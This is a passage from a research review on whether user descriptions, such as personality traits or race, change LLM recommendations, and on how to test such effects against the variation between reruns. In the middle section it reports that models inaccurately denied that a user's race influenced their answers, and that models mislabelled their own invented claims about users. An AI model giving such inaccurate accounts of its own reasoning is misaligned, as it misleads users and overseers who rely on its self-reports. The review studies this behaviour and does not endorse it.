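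A user description that explains only a small share of the variance in a model's scores can also visibly change its list of recommendations, because the list has a cut-off. Suppose a model scores 1,000 films and recommends the top 15. Adding a description of the user then changes the scores, so that the description accounts for 5% of their variance and the original scores for the other 95%. If the scores are normally distributed, three or four of the 15 films will typically change. The films with the highest original scores will mostly stay, and those near the cut-off will be replaced. This is close to what the second view predicts.

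Hu and Collier also found that describing a person to a model improved its predictions of survey answers more when the person's characteristics were better predictors of the answer. This evidence is also indirect, because the model was predicting what the person would say, not advising them. But it fits the contrast between investment advice, where a stated attitude to risk has a large effect, and film recommendations, where a trait is much less useful for choosing what to recommend.

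### The reply from the first view

Someone who thinks that models follow the description can accept much of this, because lists can be too similar across users and still differ in the direction each user's personality predicts. For example, an introvert and an extravert might receive the same 11 famous films, plus four quiet dramas for the introvert and four party comedies for the extravert. The lists share 11 of the 19 distinct films, a Jaccard similarity of 0.58. Most of each list is generic, but every film that differs is a directional match. Popularity scores could miss this difference entirely, since many quiet dramas are famous.

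The streaming study offers some support for this reply. About 18% of the users went on to watch only things they had not watched before. For them, the lists based on written summaries were more uniform, drawing on a much smaller part of the catalogue, but scored about 32% higher on a standard measure of ranking accuracy. For everyone else, they scored about 28% lower. The summaries also came from viewing histories, which give far more information about a person's taste in films than the word "introverted" does.

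## The case that stereotypes and single cues drive the change

A model could give an introvert a list of films that differs greatly from the baseline, and even contains more quiet dramas, without inferring what this particular introvert would enjoy. The word "introvert" might have outweighed everything else in the message. The model might also have chosen films for a stereotypical introvert, or filled gaps in the description with invented details. On the third view, even the large swings in investment advice may not reflect the person who asked.

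Much of the evidence is about investors, or about race, gender and age, rather than personality, because researchers can check a model against financial rules and official statistics.

### One cue can crowd out the rest

If a user writes only "I am introverted", a model that relies on that single cue isn't ignoring anything else the user said. Relying on one cue becomes a problem when the description is longer. For example, a model might recommend a silent retreat to a user who says they are introverted, are travelling with two teenagers and want to learn to surf.

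In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo tested for this in investment advice. They made up 1,000 clients, each with an age, income, savings, debts, family situation, time horizon, goals and one of four levels of risk tolerance, from "conservative" to "aggressive". In real life, older clients tend to have more savings, which makes it hard to tell which of the two a model has reacted to, so Ross and Lo made the main attributes almost unrelated to one another. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 (Nano, Mini and the full model) then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency.

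To find out which attributes mattered, Ross and Lo fitted a second, much simpler model that predicts the language model's answers:

1. They grouped the 20 products into seven classes, such as stocks, bonds and cash, and recorded the percentage of each client's money in each class.
2. For each class, they fitted a simple model that predicts this percentage from the client's attributes. One candidate was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each sorting clients by questions such as "Is their risk tolerance aggressive?" The other was a weighted sum of the attributes. They kept whichever made better predictions for clients left out of the fitting.
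3. They checked the fit. For GPT-4o's stock allocations, the simple model reproduced 88% of the variation between clients. Where the fit is poor, the remaining step means little.
4. They credited each attribute with its contribution to the predictions and converted the contributions into shares that add up to 1.

Feature concentration summarizes these shares. If attribute $j$ has share $s_j$ and there are $k$ attributes, then

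$$FC = \sum_{j=1}^{k} s_j^2$$

For GPT-4o's stock allocations, the concentration, which is the sum of the squared attribute shares, was 0.78. With four attributes, the concentration ranges from 0.25, when all have equal shares, to 1, when one has the entire share. If risk tolerance had a share of 0.85 and the other three had 0.05 each, it would be 0.7225 + 0.0075, or 0.73.

The table shows the share of the most important attribute for three of the seven classes. For stocks and bonds, that attribute was risk tolerance, and for tax-advantaged accounts it was whether the client had an education goal.

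| Model | Stocks: risk tolerance | Bonds: risk tolerance | Tax-advantaged accounts: education goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% | 73% |

Ross and Lo estimate that risk tolerance carried 57 to 88% of the weight in most models' recommendations. The stock and bond recommendations of GPT-4o and Nano fit that range, while those of Mini and the full GPT-5.4 fall below it. Income contributed very little. Age and time horizon mattered much less than risk tolerance, except in GPT-5.4, which spread the weight more evenly.

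The models' portfolios varied between clients. Ross and Lo compared them using a version of Jaccard similarity that accounts for the percentage allocated to each product as well as the choice of products. GPT-4o's portfolios overlapped least, at 0.26 on average, compared with 0.33 to 0.38 for the GPT-5.4 models. But GPT-4o also relied most heavily on one attribute, so two users can get very different recommendations from a model that has used only one line of each description.

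Researchers disagree about whether this reliance is a fault. Fieberg and colleagues also found it and, according to Ross and Lo, consider it broadly appropriate. In standard portfolio theory, an investor's attitude to risk determines how much to hold in risky assets, so it should matter a lot. Ross and Lo reply that suitability rules require an adviser to consider a client's capacity to bear losses as well as their willingness. A 30-year-old with a steady income and a 68-year-old who needs the money in two years may both call themselves aggressive investors, but only the 30-year-old can wait for the market to recover. Ross and Lo add that stated willingness is unreliable, because people overstate it when markets are rising and understate it after losses.

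The argument about capacity is convincing, but good advice can also produce high concentration. The menu included a college savings plan, which is useful mainly to people saving for education, so it makes sense for a single attribute to decide who gets one. Concentration is also lowest when every attribute counts equally, and a sensible adviser would give debt more weight than marital status. The stronger evidence against the models is that income barely mattered for decisions that should depend on it.

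Cho and colleagues' results for poorer investors showed that models can use information about wealth. The two experiments' results may differ because a model relies less on cues about risk tolerance when the user states it explicitly. This is a guess, since the experiments used different tasks and mostly different models. If it is right, a trait label might have less effect when the user also states a preference, because the model could use that preference instead of inferring one from the trait.

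Web search did not eliminate the models' reliance on risk tolerance. When Ross and Lo required the models to search first, risk tolerance's share in GPT-4o's cash allocations fell from 82% to 42%, but its share in stock allocations fell only from 88% to 81%. Its share in Mini's stock allocations rose from 54% to 63%. Searching also made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients, perhaps because every search turned up the same popular products.

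### Guesses based on a group

A stereotype applies what people believe about a group to one member of it. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues asked seven chatbots to recommend US universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some of the roughly 120,000 requests revealed nothing about the user. Others stated the user's race ("keep in mind, I am Black"), mentioned something that people associate with a racial group, such as a charity or a sport, or used a dialect. The researchers then looked up what proportion of people at each recommended place shared the user's race.

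Stating a race raised that proportion sharply for Black, Hispanic and Asian users. Associations raised it less but consistently, and dialect had little effect. White users got much the same places whatever they revealed, because the baseline recommendations already resembled those for White users. Similarly, if a personality description barely changes a list, the model may not be using it, or its usual recommendations may already suit that kind of person.

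Kantharuban and colleagues then asked the models, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The answers did not reliably show whether it had. In the neighbourhoods Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended, an average of 12.5% of residents were Black when the request revealed nothing about the user's race. For Black users, the average was 36.5% when the model's answer was yes, and 17.1%, still above that baseline, when its answer was no. When users only hinted at their race, the models acknowledged an influence at most 7.7% of the time. Someone who wants to know whether the word "introverted" affected a list will therefore learn more by repeating the request without it than by asking the chatbot.

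More recently, in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B real users' film-viewing or music-listening histories and asked for recommendations. They then repeated the request with one extra sentence giving the user's gender, age or both. As a control, they reworded the original request in three ways that added no personal information. On average, the extra sentence changed the recommendations more than the rewording did.

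To find the direction of the change, Gan and Dong compared each item's popularity among users of the same gender or age with its popularity among all users. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the extra sentence moved the recommendations towards items especially popular with the user's group. This happened even though the model had the user's own history, which is far better evidence of what they like.

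The shift towards the group's favourites seems to have done little to make the lists more accurate for individual users. Gan and Dong reordered the recommendations to demote items popular with the group, which cut the shift by 62% on average. The top 20 then more often included an item the user had liked, although another measure of accuracy fell slightly.

Models can also guess who people are from what they like. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some of these topics were stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian users or laziness for people of low socio-economic status. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the user's group from the model's internal activity. For Google's Gemma 2, the classifier predicted an Asian user at the end of 98.8% of the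 conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% of the neutral ones.

The three models almost never revealed these assumptions when asked directly, naming the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers to questions such as "What is my race?" But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian interests asked Llama 3.1 for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Even when users stated their gender, the classifier read the wrong one from Llama's internal activity up to 39% of the time if they then discussed interests associated with another gender.

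These results suggest that a personality description may affect recommendations beyond the trait itself, because the model may associate the trait with a type of person and that type with certain products. However, Neplenbroek and colleagues mixed traits with food, drinks and hobbies in the same conversations, so their results do not show how strong a cue the traits were. They also tested only small models. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) adds some evidence that such internal signals affect the output. Suppressing the signal for a particular demographic cue reduced that cue's influence, but only for some models and some attributes.

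*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several cues for the same groups and found that they changed models' behaviour in different ways. A finding about a stated race may therefore not hold for a dialect associated with it, let alone for "I am introverted". The demographic studies show that a few words about a person can shift recommendations towards a group's typical choices, but not how far a personality label would shift them.

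### Details the user never gave

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes memory, which is what a system has kept from the user's own words, from inference, which is a conclusion about the user that those words do not state. If a user says they are introverted, the system could keep that as a memory, but "the user lives alone and avoids parties" would be an inference, and possibly a false one.

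*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how often models make unsupported claims of this kind, using 150 fictional users. Each user had a profile of 15 attributes, but the models saw only three facts. For one user, they saw that she or he worked as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, had recently been on a rock-climbing trip and had a cat called Pixel that had knocked over some coffee. Twelve models then completed six tasks for each user, including planning a weekend in an unfamiliar city and choosing a $100 birthday present.

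Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted every claim about the user from the responses, 143,616 in all, and compared each one with the three facts. It put the claims into four categories:

- **Grounded:** the claim restates a fact. The engineer enjoys rock climbing.
- **Reasonable:** the claim goes one common-sense step further. Someone who was still watching anime at 4am might be a night owl.
- **Stereotype:** the claim rests on the user's occupation or group. The engineer's flat has a modern, functional design.
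- **Fabricated:** nothing supports the claim. The engineer is looking to meet someone who shares their passion for adventure.

Only the three facts counted as support. If a model's guess matched the hidden profile, the claim was still unsupported, because the model hadn't seen the profile. A human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels. The two sets of labels matched on the exact category for 90% of the claims, and on whether the claim was supported for 95%. The line between a reasonable inference and a stereotype is still debatable, since one late night, for example, is weak evidence that someone is a night owl.

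About 42% of the claims were stereotyped or fabricated. The rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, and it depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Grounded | Reasonable | Stereotype | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 15% | 27% | 20% | 38% |
| Recommendation letter | 12% | 40% | 8% | 40% |
| What stresses the user most | 22% | 38% | 9% | 31% |
| Weekend itinerary | 26% | 35% | 10% | 29% |
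| Dating profile | 34% | 38% | 5% | 24% |
| Birthday present | 40% | 33% | 9% | 18% |

The itinerary and the present are the closest to ordinary recommendations. The present had the lowest rate of unsupported claims, because a model can choose something for a hobby the user has mentioned, such as a chalk bag for a climber, whereas it has to make up more for an itinerary. In every task, fabricated claims, which had no obvious basis in a stereotype of any group, outnumbered stereotyped ones, and overall they were about three times as common. Stereotypes therefore explain only a minority of the unsupported claims.

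Some of the invented details came from the instructions. The prompt told the models to be "specific and personalized", and a convincing letter of recommendation needs more than three facts about a job, a hobby and a cat. Sun and colleagues also counted claims that the request itself implies, such as that someone who asks for a weekend itinerary is planning a trip, so they treat the rates for such tasks as upper limits. More importantly, they counted what the models wrote about users, not what the models recommended. A model might choose the chalk bag because the user climbs and then add an invented reason for it. The study therefore shows that the explanations are unreliable, but not that invented details changed the choices.

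Sun and colleagues' results give no sign that having each model check its own work, an obvious safeguard, would identify the more careful models. They asked 12 models to label the claims in their own responses and compared the results with the judge's. Qwen3-8B labeled 13% of its claims unsupported, the lowest rate of any model, while the judge labeled 49% unsupported, the highest. Kimi K2.5 labeled 58% of its claims unsupported, and the judge 43%. Models with lower self-reported rates tended to have higher rates from the judge (a rank correlation of −0.60), though with so few models, the true relationship could be anywhere from strongly negative to about zero.

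This is probably because the models apply the labels differently. A lenient model labels most of its guesses reasonable, while a strict one flags them. Self-checking was more useful for comparing responses from the same model. For nine of the 12 models, it was fairly good at picking out the responses that the judge also rated worse than usual for that model. The models also did much better when asked only what they could infer from the three facts, with the judge rejecting just 1 to 5% of the inferences. They seem able to identify what the facts support when asked directly, and to go beyond it when asked to write something personal.

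The rate of unsupported claims was also lower for fictional users who went against stereotypes. A third of the users fitted common stereotypes, a third had no strong connection with any, and a third went against them, such as a kindergarten teacher who knits and had just deadlifted 500 pounds. The rate was 45% for the stereotypical users, 44% for the neutral ones and 37% for those who went against type. Perhaps an unusual combination of facts leaves the models without a familiar stereotype to rely on. If so, people who want recommendations that fit them have a reason to mention unusual details about themselves as well as their personality traits.

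Invented details could do more damage once a system stores them. In a small test with two of the users, GPT-5.5 had recorded about 125 inferred attributes after eight rounds of conversation. One was an "urban professional lifestyle", which it kept even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models had instructions to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so some build-up was inevitable. Still, Sun and colleagues found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because of something the user said later.

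### When is a guess about the group reasonable?

Any recommendation based only on a trait is a guess about a group, since "introvert" describes millions of people. If every such guess were a stereotype, no response to a trait label could count as good personalization. A better test is whether the size of the change matches how much the trait reveals about the user.

Suppose that introversion and a taste for quiet films have a correlation of $r$, and that a user is $z$ standard deviations more introverted than average. If nothing else is known about the user, the best linear prediction of their taste, also in standard deviations, is

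$$\hat{t} = rz, \qquad \text{with a typical error of } \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

If introversion had a correlation of 0.2 with a taste for quiet films, a user one standard deviation more introverted than average would be predicted to like quiet films 0.2 standard deviations more than average. The typical error of that prediction would be 0.98 standard deviations, compared with 1 without the trait. If both follow a normal distribution, about 58% of users this introverted would like quiet films more than the average person does, and 42% would like them less. Given those odds, a model could reasonably replace two or three loud films in a list of 15 with quiet ones. Filling all 15 places with chamber dramas would also change the list in the predicted direction, but it would treat a slight tendency as if it held for every introvert.

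In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefits and harms of guessing people's views from their demographic groups. They had seven models predict how each of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of social attitudes, answered 55 questions. Adding a demographic profile to the prompt improved the predictions of five models. The average correlation with people's real answers rose from 0.34 to 0.61 for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 0.58 to 0.61 for GPT-5.1. The study tested predictions of opinions, not recommendations, but it shows that knowing a person's group can make a model's guesses more accurate.

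For 81% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the centre of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. When Zhong and colleagues used another group member's answers instead of the model's, the figure was about 50%. They call the model's tendency stereotyping. But someone who knows only a person's group can hardly do better than predict its typical answers, so even an ideal forecaster with only that information would score high on this measure. The model is making an error only if it still gives the group's typical answers when it has better information about the individual.

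Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with simulated conversations about careers or investments, which showed more of how each person thinks. GPT-5.1 moved away from the stereotype, with its figure falling from 81% to 32%, but its predictions did not improve. Their correlation with people's real answers was 0.54 after conversations about careers and 0.57 after those about investments, slightly worse than with no information. Other models gained more from the conversations. Qwen2.5 72B predicted better with them than with no information, but it stayed much closer to group averages than GPT-5.1 did.

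A wrong guess also does more harm when it removes options than when it adds them, because users can skip a bad suggestion but cannot see what the model left out. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models 100 requests for advice on behalf of 50 fictional users. For each request, they pooled the models' suggestions and identified those that would be useful to each user. GPT-5.4 included 87% of the useful suggestions without a user profile and 34% with one. The other models also included fewer when given a profile, and the useful suggestions they omitted varied with characteristics such as the user's gender, age and physical health.

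That drop somewhat overstates the harm. Long, general answers score higher on this measure, and many people would rather have five well-chosen ideas than 20. Wang and colleagues themselves say such changes are not always harmful. The link with gender is harder to defend, because the comparison covered only suggestions that would have been useful to the person who did not get them.

Kantharuban and colleagues point out that ignoring a user's identity can be as unhelpful as assuming too much from it. A Black student who mentions their race when asking about universities may want to hear about historically Black colleges, and a model that treats everyone the same would leave them out. A user who writes in a dialect or mentions a hobby has not asked for answers tailored to their identity. By this reasoning, a chatbot has more reason to use a trait that the user states in the request than one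 it has inferred from old conversations.

Current models do not seem to make this distinction reliably. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) tested models that take spoken questions, using some requests for answers suited to the user's gender or age and others where neither was relevant. Models that stereotyped less by gender also tended to personalize less by gender when asked to, and the pattern was weaker for age. Making the user's characteristics explicit improved personalization but also increased stereotyping. A model that gives introverts the same list as everyone else may avoid stereotypes only because it makes little use of what users say about themselves.

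The same change in advice can be right for one person and wrong for another with the same label. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) found that six models gave more cautious advice on everyday social dilemmas, and more often suggested avoiding the situation, when users said they were autistic. Some of the autistic adults interviewed for the study thought this could be helpful, but it could also feel patronizing, depending on what the person was trying to do. Similarly, a model can't tell from the trait alone whether an introvert who asks how to spend Saturday wants a day alone or is trying to make friends.

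## Is the change larger than the variation between repeated runs?

Before using any of the three views to explain a change in a model's recommendations, a tester has to show that the change is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same request. Comparing one list made with a personality description to one made without it can't show this. If adding "I am introverted" to a request for ten films brings in four new titles, repeating the original request might have brought in four new titles too.

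Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, measured how much answers vary between repeated runs for 200 questions that call for a list. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity each question 50 times with the location set to Germany and 50 times with it set to the United States, without logging in. Pairs of answers to the same question had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.60, which for ten-item lists means sharing seven or eight items. The first item differed in 32% of pairs. For a question about board games, one set of 50 runs produced 105 different items.

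Some questions get much more consistent answers than others. Objective questions got more consistent answers than subjective ones, and questions the researchers wrote got more consistent answers than those from existing collections, including real users' chats. A request for films or hotels is subjective, so its answers may vary more than average. A tester therefore has to measure the variation for the exact request rather than assume a score of 0.60.

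Web search results also vary between identical users. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) created accounts that differed in a single feature, and added a duplicate account to measure this variation. On both Google and Bing, only logging in and the user's location had a measurable effect. Search history, clicks and profile details made no more difference than the noise between identical accounts.

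### Testing for an effect

The same idea gives a test for user descriptions:

1. Write two versions of a request that are identical except that one includes the description.
2. Send each version several times, alternating between the two. Start a new chat each time, with memory off.
3. Calculate the Jaccard similarity for every pair of lists from the same version, and average it for each version. Then do the same for every pair with one list from each version.
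4. Subtract the similarity between versions from the average similarity within them.

In symbols, the gap is

$$G = \frac{J_{\text{baseline}} + J_{\text{introvert}}}{2} - J_{\text{between}}$$

If the description has no effect, lists from different versions should be about as similar as lists from the same version, so the gap should be close to zero.

The timing of the runs in step 2 matters because a company can change how its model runs without announcing a new version. If all the baseline runs took place on Monday and all the others on Tuesday, an overnight change could look like an effect of the description. New chats prevent one request from influencing the next. When Hannák and colleagues searched Google for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, the second search returned shops in Hawaii, although they were in Boston.

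Suppose each version runs five times and every list has ten films. Seven films appear in all five baseline lists, and the other three in each list appear in no other list. The introvert's lists follow the same pattern, and four of their seven recurring films also recur in the baseline lists. Two lists from the same version share 7 of 13 different films, a similarity of 0.54. Two lists from different versions share 4 of 16, a similarity of 0.25, which is 0.29 lower.

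A permutation test shows how easily chance could produce a gap this large. If the description had no effect, it would be arbitrary which lists carry the label "baseline" and which carry "introvert". The tester therefore mixes up the labels and recalculates the gap. There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten lists to call "baseline", and they give these results:

| Lists labelled "baseline" | Number of ways | Similarity within groups | Similarity between groups | Gap |
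|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five from one version | 2 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Four from one version, one from the other | 50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Three from one version, two from the other | 200 | 0.37 | 0.39 | −0.02 |

Only two of the 252 labellings give a gap of 0.29, the true one and the same split with the labels swapped. The p-value is the share of labellings that give a gap at least as large as the real one, so it is 2/252, or about 0.008. With five runs per version, the p-value can never be lower, because swapping the two labels leaves this gap unchanged.

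Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) developed a general test of this kind in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They explain that the tester must relabel the outputs, not the similarity scores. The ten lists in the example produce 45 scores, but each list contributes to nine of them, so one odd list can lower all nine. Treating the 45 scores as separate evidence would make the result look far more certain than it is.

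With 20 runs per version there are about 138 billion labellings, too many to try. Rauba and colleagues instead draw a random sample of $B$ labellings, count the number $c$ that give a result at least as large as the real one, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}$$

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used relabelling to check whether the user's country changed the answers. Their similarity score also gave more weight to items near the top of the list. The average gap between Germany and the United States was at most 0.04 for any chatbot. But on 34 of the 200 questions, the gap exceeded 0.10 for at least one chatbot, which never happened when they shuffled the country labels. An average over many requests can therefore hide a clear effect on a few. Introversion might similarly affect holiday recommendations but not laptop recommendations.

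A low p-value shows that the two versions produce different lists, not that the difference is large or in the predicted direction. Jaccard similarity also ignores order, which can change even when the items don't. In *Ask Again*, when two answers contained exactly the same items, the first item differed about 8% of the time. To test whether a description moves quiet dramas up the list, a tester can keep the relabelling and replace Jaccard similarity with a score that depends on rank.

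### How many runs are enough?

With three runs per version, there are only 20 ways to assign the version labels to the six runs, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Even two completely different sets of lists would miss the usual threshold of 0.05. With four runs per version, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03.

Testing several descriptions raises the number of runs required. Someone who tests high and low levels of all five Big Five traits runs ten tests, each of which could give a false alarm. The simplest remedy, which Rauba and colleagues also suggest, is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005. Five runs per version can't produce a p-value that low, but six can, because the lowest possible p-value with six is 2/924, or about 0.002.

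These minimums apply to lists that separate as neatly as those in the example. Real lists are messier, and a test with few runs can easily miss a real effect. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) simulated tests on the number of brands a model names. With five runs per condition, a test detected a large effect only 15 to 19% of the time. Reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs. These figures are a rough guide for film lists, since counting brands differs from comparing which films appear. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells this kind of monitoring, and corrected an earlier version of the paper because some of its results came from synthetic data. Still, finding no effect in five runs is weak evidence that there is none.

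Żatuchin's corrected version no longer recommends a fixed number of runs. It advises a small pilot to compare how much answers vary between reruns ($V_{\text{rerun}}$) with how much they vary between the conditions of interest ($V_{\text{condition}}$). The reliability of an average over $n$ runs is

$$R = \frac{V_{\text{condition}}}{V_{\text{condition}} + V_{\text{rerun}}/n}$$

and setting $R$ to 0.8, a common standard, gives $n = 4V_{\text{rerun}}/V_{\text{condition}}$. If reruns vary as much as the conditions do, four runs are enough. If they vary five times as much, it takes 20. The ratio differs greatly between tasks. Five runs gave a reliability of 0.96 for telling 250 different questions apart, but only 0.27 for five versions of a single question about gifts, and that second estimate was very uncertain. Adding a personality description to one request is more like the gift question.

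The ratio also depends on which outcome is measured. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked models to generate creative ideas and measured what explained the differences in their output. The prompt explained 36% of the variance in the quality of the ideas and reruns explained 11%, but for the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and reruns 34%. A personality description could therefore clearly change which films a model recommends, while its effect on how many it recommends is too small to distinguish from the variation between reruns.

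A tester may want to know whether one item, such as a particular quiet film, appears more often for introverts. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, call a single run "essentially uninformative" for this purpose. After seven runs, their estimate of how often a brand appears had a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a brand that appears in 80% of answers from one that appears in 20%, but not to rank brands that appear about equally often.

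It can be even harder to tell which item a model most often puts first. *Ask Again* found that when two items came first almost equally often, eight runs identified the more frequent one only about half the time, and 25 runs did so only 60% of the time.

### An audit of brand recommendations

In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) compared how much recommendations varied for the same user description and between different ones. They wrote ten descriptions of buyers, including a US founder working alone without outside funding, a purchasing executive at a large US company and a bargain-hunting British consumer. Each request began with "I'm a" and one of the descriptions, followed by a question such as which customer-management software is best. The models could search the web.

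The audit tested GPT-5.4 mini at low and high reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low effort. GPT-5.4 mini answered eight questions and Claude answered four, with ten runs for each combination of question and description and 2,000 runs in total. Two other models then identified the brands each answer recommended, and a brand counted only if both identified it.

| Model | Similarity, same description | Similarity, different descriptions | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
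|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low effort | 0.467 | 0.346 | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high effort | 0.505 | 0.343 | 0.16 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.424 | 0.222 | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.26 |

In every configuration, the recommended brands were more alike between runs with the same description than between runs with different descriptions, and none of the intervals for this difference includes zero. The intervals are based on only eight questions, or four for Claude, so it is hard to say how far the result extends to other products.

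Consistency also depended on the description. The similarity between reruns was 0.65 for an American who runs an online shop but 0.27 for a finance manager in Germany. The formula for the gap therefore averages the variation in both versions. A tester who measured only the baseline's variation could mistake a description that makes answers less consistent for one that steers them towards different products.

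The audit also calculated a replacement rate for brands grouped by how well known they were. The rate is one minus the similarity between the recommendations for different user descriptions. It was 20 to 29% for market leaders and 39 to 75% for mid-market brands. This fits the view that popular items persist whatever users say about themselves, but the rates include ordinary variation between reruns. Even when the description stays the same, the rate across all brands is 49 to 58%. Market leaders may therefore have a low rate partly because they appear in nearly every run anyway, and the change in description can't account for the whole 75%.

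The rates for separate groups also fit poorly with Claude's overall result. A similarity of 0.222 between descriptions means an overall replacement rate of 78%, but no group with enough data for Claude had a rate above 39%. Much of the change may have involved brands outside those groups.

The authors work for Unusual, a company with a commercial interest in how chatbots recommend brands. Their paper argues that companies need separate marketing content for different types of buyer, and a large effect of user descriptions supports that argument. The descriptions give buyers' circumstances, not their personalities. It is sensible to recommend German accounting software to a German finance manager, who may need it, but introversion has no such direct link to a product.

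Like the investment tests by Bakshi and colleagues, the main comparison has no baseline without a description. But every request begins with a description in the same format, so the presence of an extra sentence can't explain the differences.

The within and between figures also come from samples of different sizes. For the within figure, Jack and colleagues compared the brands from five runs of a description with the brands from its other five runs. For the between figure, they compared all ten runs of one description with all ten of another. Larger samples usually overlap more, because each one is more likely to include the brands that appear only occasionally. If every brand had a one-in-five chance of appearing in any run, two sets of five runs would have a similarity of about 0.51, and two sets of ten about 0.81. The within figure is therefore probably too low for a fair comparison,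 which makes the gap between the two figures too small.

The bias could go the other way if each run kept adding brands that never appeared again. In the film example, where three titles in every list appear in no other list, combining five runs would lower the similarity from 0.54 to 0.19, and combining ten would lower it to 0.10. Product categories contain a limited number of brands, so an understated gap seems more likely. Comparing five runs with five in both calculations would remove the mismatch.

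An earlier study, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), includes the baseline that the audit lacks. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash nine recommendation questions, on subjects such as films, restaurants and companies to work with or admire. They compared repeated requests without user information with requests that included different users' profiles. They also had 800 real users of ChatGPT and Gemini ask the same questions from their own accounts.

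The answers varied more across profiles and across real accounts than across plain reruns. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of plain reruns but only 35% of the answers real users received. The comparison with real accounts is harder to interpret, because an account on a chatbot's website differs from a plain request in other ways besides what it reveals about the user. The profiles are better evidence that describing the user can add variation beyond that of reruns, but the results don't show which parts of a profile mattered or whether a single personality trait would be enough.

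### Wording can change the list too

Adding "I am introverted" changes the words in the prompt as well as the information about the user, and models can respond very differently to requests that mean the same thing. A companion study, *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026), compared requests such as "best CRM" and "top CRM", where CRM is customer-management software. Responses had a similarity of 0.50 to 0.61 when the same request was rerun, and 0.29 when only the wording differed. More reasoning effort made little difference.

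That 0.29 lies within the range of 0.22 to 0.35 that the audit found between different buyers. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the audit combined ten runs into each set and the wording study compared single runs. But they show that part of the gap between requests with and without a description could come from the change in wording. Web search may make the problem worse, since a small change in the request can lead the model to different pages. Investment advice seems much less sensitive to wording, since rewording the client profiles made little difference in tests by Bakshi and colleagues.

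Adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompt is a useful control. If "I am left-handed" changes a film list as much as "I am introverted" does, the trait probably isn't responsible for the change. Comparing "I am introverted" with "I am extraverted" is another good check, because the two sentences have the same form. Neither check replaces the comparison with the baseline.

The tester should also try several wordings of the same description. In their audit, Jack and colleagues tried "I'm a", "Acting as a" and no prefix for one buyer and a few questions. The similarity between reruns varied by about 0.04 across these wordings, well below the gaps of 0.12 to 0.20. But the check measured only how consistent the answers were under each wording, and two wordings could give equally consistent answers that recommend different brands. "Acting as a" could also assign the model a role instead of describing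 the user.

Evidence from assigned roles suggests that the format of a description can matter more than small changes in wording. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tested nine formats, each in two phrasings, and measured how unevenly models stereotyped different demographic groups. The format had a significant effect on this unevenness, but the phrasing did not. Some prompts stated an identity directly, as in "You are a Hispanic woman", and others gave the same information through an interviewer's questions and a person's answers. Although the prompts were in English, Google's Gemma 3 wrote 36.5% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic characters in another language when given the direct format, and none when given the interview format.

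These models were writing as the person, so the results don't show how much a user's wording affects recommendations. They do give a reason to test substantially different formats, such as a sentence in the request, a saved profile and an answer to the chatbot's question. Swapping "I am introverted" for "I'm an introvert" may reveal very little.

### Why later replies are harder to compare

People often continue the conversation after the first list, but from then on the two versions differ in more than the description. Suppose the introvert's first list includes a quiet Danish drama and the baseline list doesn't. If the user asks for "more like the Danish one", the next list will differ because of that request, even if the word "introverted" no longer affects the recommendations.

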